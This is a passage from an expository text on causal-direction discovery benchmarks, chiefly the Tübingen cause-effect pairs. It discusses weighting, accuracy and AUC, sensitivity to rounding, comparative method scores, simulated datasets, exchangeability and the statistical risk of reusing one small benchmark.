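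An experiment would be the best way to establish a direction, but for most of these data one cannot be run now, so the compilers imagined one instead. One pair, from a German highway, records whether a day is a working day or a holiday and the number of cars. Declaring an extra holiday would change the traffic, but telling thousands of drivers to stay at home would not create a holiday, so the type of day is the cause. Another pair comes from a real experiment, in which psychologists blended photographs of faces from female to male and asked people which sex they saw. The blend must be the cause because the experimenters chose it.

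The direction of other pairs is open to dispute. One pair gives the growth of population and of total food consumption in 174 countries, mostly over five-year periods. Mooij and colleagues take population as the cause because more people eat more. They acknowledge that well-fed people may have more children, and that harvests and conflicts affect both variables, but expect these influences to be minor over such short periods. However, a war or famine can change both within months. If a common cause produces much of the dependence, neither direction fully describes the relationship, but the benchmark still scores only one as correct.

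Many of the pairs are also closely related. Seven relate the age of abalone to a measure of their size, and a method that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Mooij and colleagues therefore give each dataset a total weight of 1, so each abalone pair counts as 1/7. Twelve pairs come from United Nations country statistics, so each counts as 1/12. Eight of those twelve relate the latitude of a capital to life expectancy, for men and women in four periods. The tests leave out five pairs in which a variable consists of several numbers. The other 95 come from 35 datasets, so statistically they count as 35 pairs.

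### The first large test

Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods and variants on these pairs. Their first measure is weighted accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{total weight of the pairs with a correct answer}}{\text{total weight of all pairs}},$$

where a failure to answer counts as a mistake. Guessing gives 50% on average.

The second measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), also accounts for confidence. For each pair, the method gives a score that is high if it strongly favours the first variable as the cause and low if it strongly favours the second. The AUC is the probability that a random pair in which the first variable really is the cause gets a higher score than a random pair in which the second is. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A method that makes many mistakes can still have a high AUC if its wrong answers have low confidence.

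The additive noise method with HSIC, in nearly the form Hoyer and colleagues first proposed, had an accuracy of 63 ± 10% and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. It was one of the best methods overall, which Mooij and colleagues call ironic because so much work had gone into improving it.

The accuracy alone is weak evidence. With 35 independent pairs, 63% means about 22 right answers, and coin tosses would get at least that many about 9% of the time. The ±10 matches a 68% interval, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 79%, which includes 50%. Testing many methods also makes it more likely that one scores well by luck. If 37 methods guessed independently, the best would typically score about 68%. The real methods are closely related, so there were fewer chances of a lucky score than this suggests, but the correction for the number of methods is still substantial.

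The AUC is more encouraging, although its error bar looks too small. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.05 if there are 95 unrelated pairs, but about 0.085 if there are 35. Even with the larger error, 0.74 is nearly three standard errors above 0.5. That would be good evidence for a single method chosen in advance, but it is not enough after a strict correction for testing 37 methods. Mooij and colleagues likewise conclude that the benchmark is too small to show that any of the methods beats chance.

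The case for the HSIC method also rests on simulations. Its variants were right for 63% to 85% of the pairs in every dataset tested, real or simulated. The simulated data violated the assumptions through non-additive noise, measurement error in both variables and, in one set, a common cause.

### What rounding does

Mooij and colleagues repeated the test after making three kinds of small change to the data, none of which should affect a sensible conclusion about causes. In one version, they rounded the more finely recorded variable until both had the same number of distinct values. In another, they added random amounts to fill the gaps between recorded values. In the third, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation one billionth of the variable's own.

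The changes hardly affected the HSIC methods. For methods that add up entropies, the result depended on the entropy estimator. An estimator that ignores repeated values did worse than chance on the real pairs, and one based on nearest neighbours often returned minus infinity in both directions, so it gave no decision. Both had done well on simulated data, which contain no rounding. An estimator based on the power spectrum was robust to the changes and reached an accuracy of 69 ± 10%, with an AUC of 0.68 ± 0.06. Its accuracy was higher than that of HSIC and its AUC was lower, but neither difference is significant. The Gaussian score did little better than chance on real pairs, probably because real variables are seldom Gaussian.

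Information-geometric causal inference, the method for relations without noise, was the most sensitive to small changes in the data. With a uniform reference distribution, two of its original versions beat chance on the unaltered data, but adding noise of a billionth of a standard deviation reduced their accuracy to chance. With a Gaussian reference distribution, some of the changes reduced accuracy to below chance. An earlier study had reported accuracies of around 80% on a smaller version of the collection with less conservative weights.

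One version did survive all the changes. It divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and picks the variable with the larger ratio as the cause. This rule does not use the relationship between the two variables, so shuffling the temperatures among the weather stations would not change its answer. It was still among the best versions of the method on the real pairs, but it did no better than chance on simulated pairs. It probably did well on the real pairs because many causes in that collection, such as the hour of the day or the day of the year, are evenly spread, which makes the ratio large.

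The precision of the records may also reveal the direction. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that causes in the collection tend to have fewer distinct values than effects, although the weather stations are an exception because their temperatures are rounded. To check that their rate-distortion method did not simply exploit this tendency, they scored it on the pairs in which both variables have many distinct values. Its AUC was 0.845 on those pairs and 0.820 on the whole collection. This is reassuring, but those pairs carry only 39% of the weight, equivalent to perhaps 14 independent pairs.

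### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the pairs, weights and programs differ. So the table uses only results that Brogueira and Figueiredo got in 2026 by running every method themselves on the same version of the Tübingen pairs.

| Method | Approach | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANM | Additive noise, independence test | 60.4% | 0.619 |
| CAM | Additive noise, likelihood | 52.3% | 0.466 |
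| HECI | Location-scale | 70.5% | 0.753 |
| LOCI | Location-scale | 61.5% | 0.574 |
| ROCHE | Location-scale | 53.0% | 0.567 |
| GPI | Bayesian | 68.7% | 0.681 |
| SLOPE | Description length | 73.3% | 0.805 |
| Rate-distortion length | Description length | 71.9% | 0.820 |
| bQCD | Description length, quantiles | 69.6% | 0.711 |
| LCUBE | Description length | 58.9% | 0.580 |
| RECI | Smaller regression error | 70.5% | 0.764 |

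If the collection still amounts to fewer than about 40 independent pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of seven or eight points, so the order of the leading methods means very little. Larger gaps are more informative. The three location-scale methods share a model class but differ in accuracy by more than 17 points, so how a model is fitted and scored seems to matter at least as much as its equation.

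The table has no post-nonlinear method because Brogueira and Figueiredo did not run one for it. They quote an accuracy of 73% and an AUC of 0.70 from an earlier paper, but in their own 2025 tests another program for the same model got an accuracy of 44.5% and an AUC of 0.413. They also quote an AUC of 0.78 for the Bayesian method of Dhir and colleagues, and accuracies of 67% for COMIC, a Bayesian description-length method, and 82% for the location-scale method of Strobl and Lasko. They are suspicious of these three results because, they say, the methods train on the benchmark itself. This is a serious objection if the training uses the known directions. But computing a marginal likelihood is no more suspect than fitting a regression, since it only requires fitting a model to each pair in both directions.

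The accuracy of the additive noise method depends heavily on the program used. It was 63% in the tests by Mooij and colleagues and 60.4% in the table, but only 39.7% in the 2025 tests, where Brogueira and Figueiredo had replaced the independence test with a faster one. Even the 60.4% is a doubtful measure of the method, because the same program was right for only 51% of simulated pairs that had additive noise. Since the method's assumptions held for those pairs, the problem must be in the regression, the independence test or the settings. The program's result on real pairs is therefore poor evidence against additive noise models.

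### Simulated pairs

Researchers can simulate as many pairs as they like and know the direction of each. Three families of simulated pairs are in common use. Mooij and colleagues created the SIM sets, each with 100 pairs of 1,000 cases. They drew the distributions and functions at random, let the noise enter the function in almost any way, and added measurement error. Other versions have a common cause, little noise, or a nearly Gaussian cause. The second family, from the researchers who proposed bQCD, has separate sets for additive, location-scale and multiplicative noise. The third, the CE sets, comes from Guyon and colleagues and includes one set that mixes artificial pairs with some of the Tübingen pairs.

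The next table gives accuracies from the 2026 tests. "SIM" is the version without a common cause.

| Method | Real pairs | Additive noise | Location-scale noise | Multiplicative noise | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCUBE | 59% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| ROCHE | 53% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| LOCI | 62% | 100% | 85% | 96% | 72% |
| bQCD | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| GPI | 69% | 86% | 84% | 81% | 84% |
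| SLOPE | 73% | 18% | 21% | 7% | 45% |
| RECI | 71% | 18% | 22% | 13% | 44% |
| Rate-distortion length | 72% | 49% | 47% | 6% | 47% |

ROCHE got every pair right in three sets but was close to guessing on real data. SLOPE had the highest accuracy on real data but was wrong for 82 of the 100 pairs with additive noise. Reversing its answers on those 100 pairs would make 82 of them correct, so it must be picking up a real asymmetry that points one way in the Tübingen pairs and the other way in those simulated pairs. Nobody seems to know what that asymmetry is. Results also differ among the simulated sets. On CE-Multi, one of the CE sets, SLOPE was right for 89% of the pairs and LCUBE for 33%.

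High scores on simulated pairs mostly show that the method and the simulation share their assumptions. In tests by Mooij and colleagues, some versions of information-geometric inference with a Gaussian reference scored above 90% when the cause was nearly Gaussian, but the same approach could fall below chance on the ordinary SIM pairs. The SIM sets also generate the effect almost exactly as Dhir and colleagues' method assumes, and its reported AUC is 0.92 on those sets, compared with 0.78 on real pairs. Simulations are still useful for finding faulty programs, like the one for additive noise, and for seeing what happens when a known assumption fails. But they can't show how often that assumption holds in real data, and in some of them the variances also reveal the direction.

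### Exchangeable data and a learned classifier

Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that the usual simulations are unrealistic because they treat the cases as independent draws from one fixed mechanism. They propose that real pairs are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, but one case may still give information about another.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 90% black balls and one with 10%, and then draws balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back. For an observer who does not know which urn was chosen, the first ball has a 50% chance of being black. If it is black, the chance that the second is black rises to 82%. The draws are therefore dependent for this observer, but would be independent if the observer knew the urn. In both cases, the 
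probability of a sequence of colors does not depend on their order.

For cause and effect, the corresponding model is

$$p(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N) = \iint \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n \mid \theta)\, p(y_n \mid x_n, \psi)\; p(\theta)\, p(\psi)\, d\theta\, d\psi.$$

Here θ is the unknown distribution of the cause and ψ is the unknown mechanism. Each is drawn once for the whole dataset, independently of the other. Brogueira and Figueiredo add hidden variables for every case, whose distributions are also unknown. If we record a person's age and height, for example, the person's genes are such a variable. They looked for these variables in the Tübingen pairs and classed 74.4% of the collection as exchangeable, 10.3% as having no clear hidden variable of this kind, and 15.3% as time series.

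These figures are a matter of judgement, because almost every real quantity depends on something with an unknown distribution. Some of the labels are also questionable. The analysis treats 365 daily readings of ozone and temperature as exchangeable, although one day's weather surely resembles the next day's more than the weather six months later.

A more basic difficulty is that a single dataset contains only one draw of θ and ψ. Given those values, the cases are independent draws from a fixed mechanism, as in the usual account, so no test on one dataset can tell the two views apart. Brogueira and Figueiredo acknowledge that the extra independences that could reveal the direction under exchangeability require many datasets with the same causal structure. With just one, the integral is the marginal likelihood that Dhir and colleagues already compare, and exchangeability describes the analyst's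 uncertainty about the mechanism.

Brogueira and Figueiredo's simulated data follow this model. For each dataset, the program picks a distribution for the cause and one for the hidden variable (uniform, Gaussian or Rayleigh), and one of eight kinds of function, such as linear, exponential or a power law. They weighted the combinations so that nine existing methods would score about as well on the simulated pairs as on the Tübingen pairs.

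Any resemblance between those scores is therefore partly built in. To allow for this, they chose the weights using eight methods and tested them on the ninth, repeating this for each method. The average gap in accuracy between simulated and real pairs was 5.2 points, compared with 7.4 for the best of the four CE sets, though the average squared gaps were practically equal. It is hard to credit this modest success to exchangeability, because the SIM sets also draw a new distribution and a new function for every pair and so are exchangeable in the same sense. The list of functions and the fitted weights are a more likely explanation.

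Brogueira and Figueiredo also trained a neural network, SynthNN, on simulated pairs to predict the direction from an image of the scatter plot. On the Tübingen pairs, it reached an average accuracy of 67.0% and an AUC of 0.714, though results varied considerably with the random starting weights. In the same tests, SLOPE reached 71.5% and 0.789, and a similar network that other researchers had trained on Tübingen pairs reached 73.3% and 0.769.

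SynthNN is described as working "only based on first principles", but information from the benchmark reached it by two routes. The weights of its training data depend on how well nine methods scored on the Tübingen pairs, and calculating those scores requires the known directions. A setting in the weighting procedure was also chosen to optimise SynthNN's own results, according to a footnote. The network never saw a real pair in training, but its score of 67.0% is probably somewhat higher than it would achieve on new pairs.

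### A hundred pairs, used again and again

The same risk applies to the whole field. Researchers have been able to see these pairs while developing methods since 2008, and a method that does badly on them is less likely to be published. Trying a few settings and keeping the best is enough to inflate the scores, even if nobody cheats.

The results of the rate-distortion method depend considerably on one setting, the width of its histogram bins. Brogueira and Figueiredo tried four standard rules for choosing it. Their default gave an accuracy of 71.9% and an AUC of 0.820, while the other three gave accuracies of 67.4% to 68.0% and AUCs of 0.747 to 0.763. They justify the default as the only rule of the four that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which is reasonable. But with any of the other rules, the method would have had a lower AUC than SLOPE and RECI.

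The additive noise method with HSIC is less open to this suspicion because Hoyer and colleagues published it when the collection had only eight pairs. Its 63% on the enlarged collection is lower than many later scores, but it may be a better estimate of the accuracy to expect on a new pair. SLOPE's 73.3% would be statistically significant for a single method chosen in advance, but not after a strict correction for the 21 methods and variants in the same comparison.

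More pairs would help more than another method, as Mooij and colleagues argued. They estimated that with about 120 independent pairs, more than three times as many as they had, an accuracy of 65% would be significant after correcting for their 37 methods. The collection has since gained eight pairs, but several share an apparatus, such as a ball track or a screen facing a light sensor, so together they would count as fewer than eight under the same weighting.
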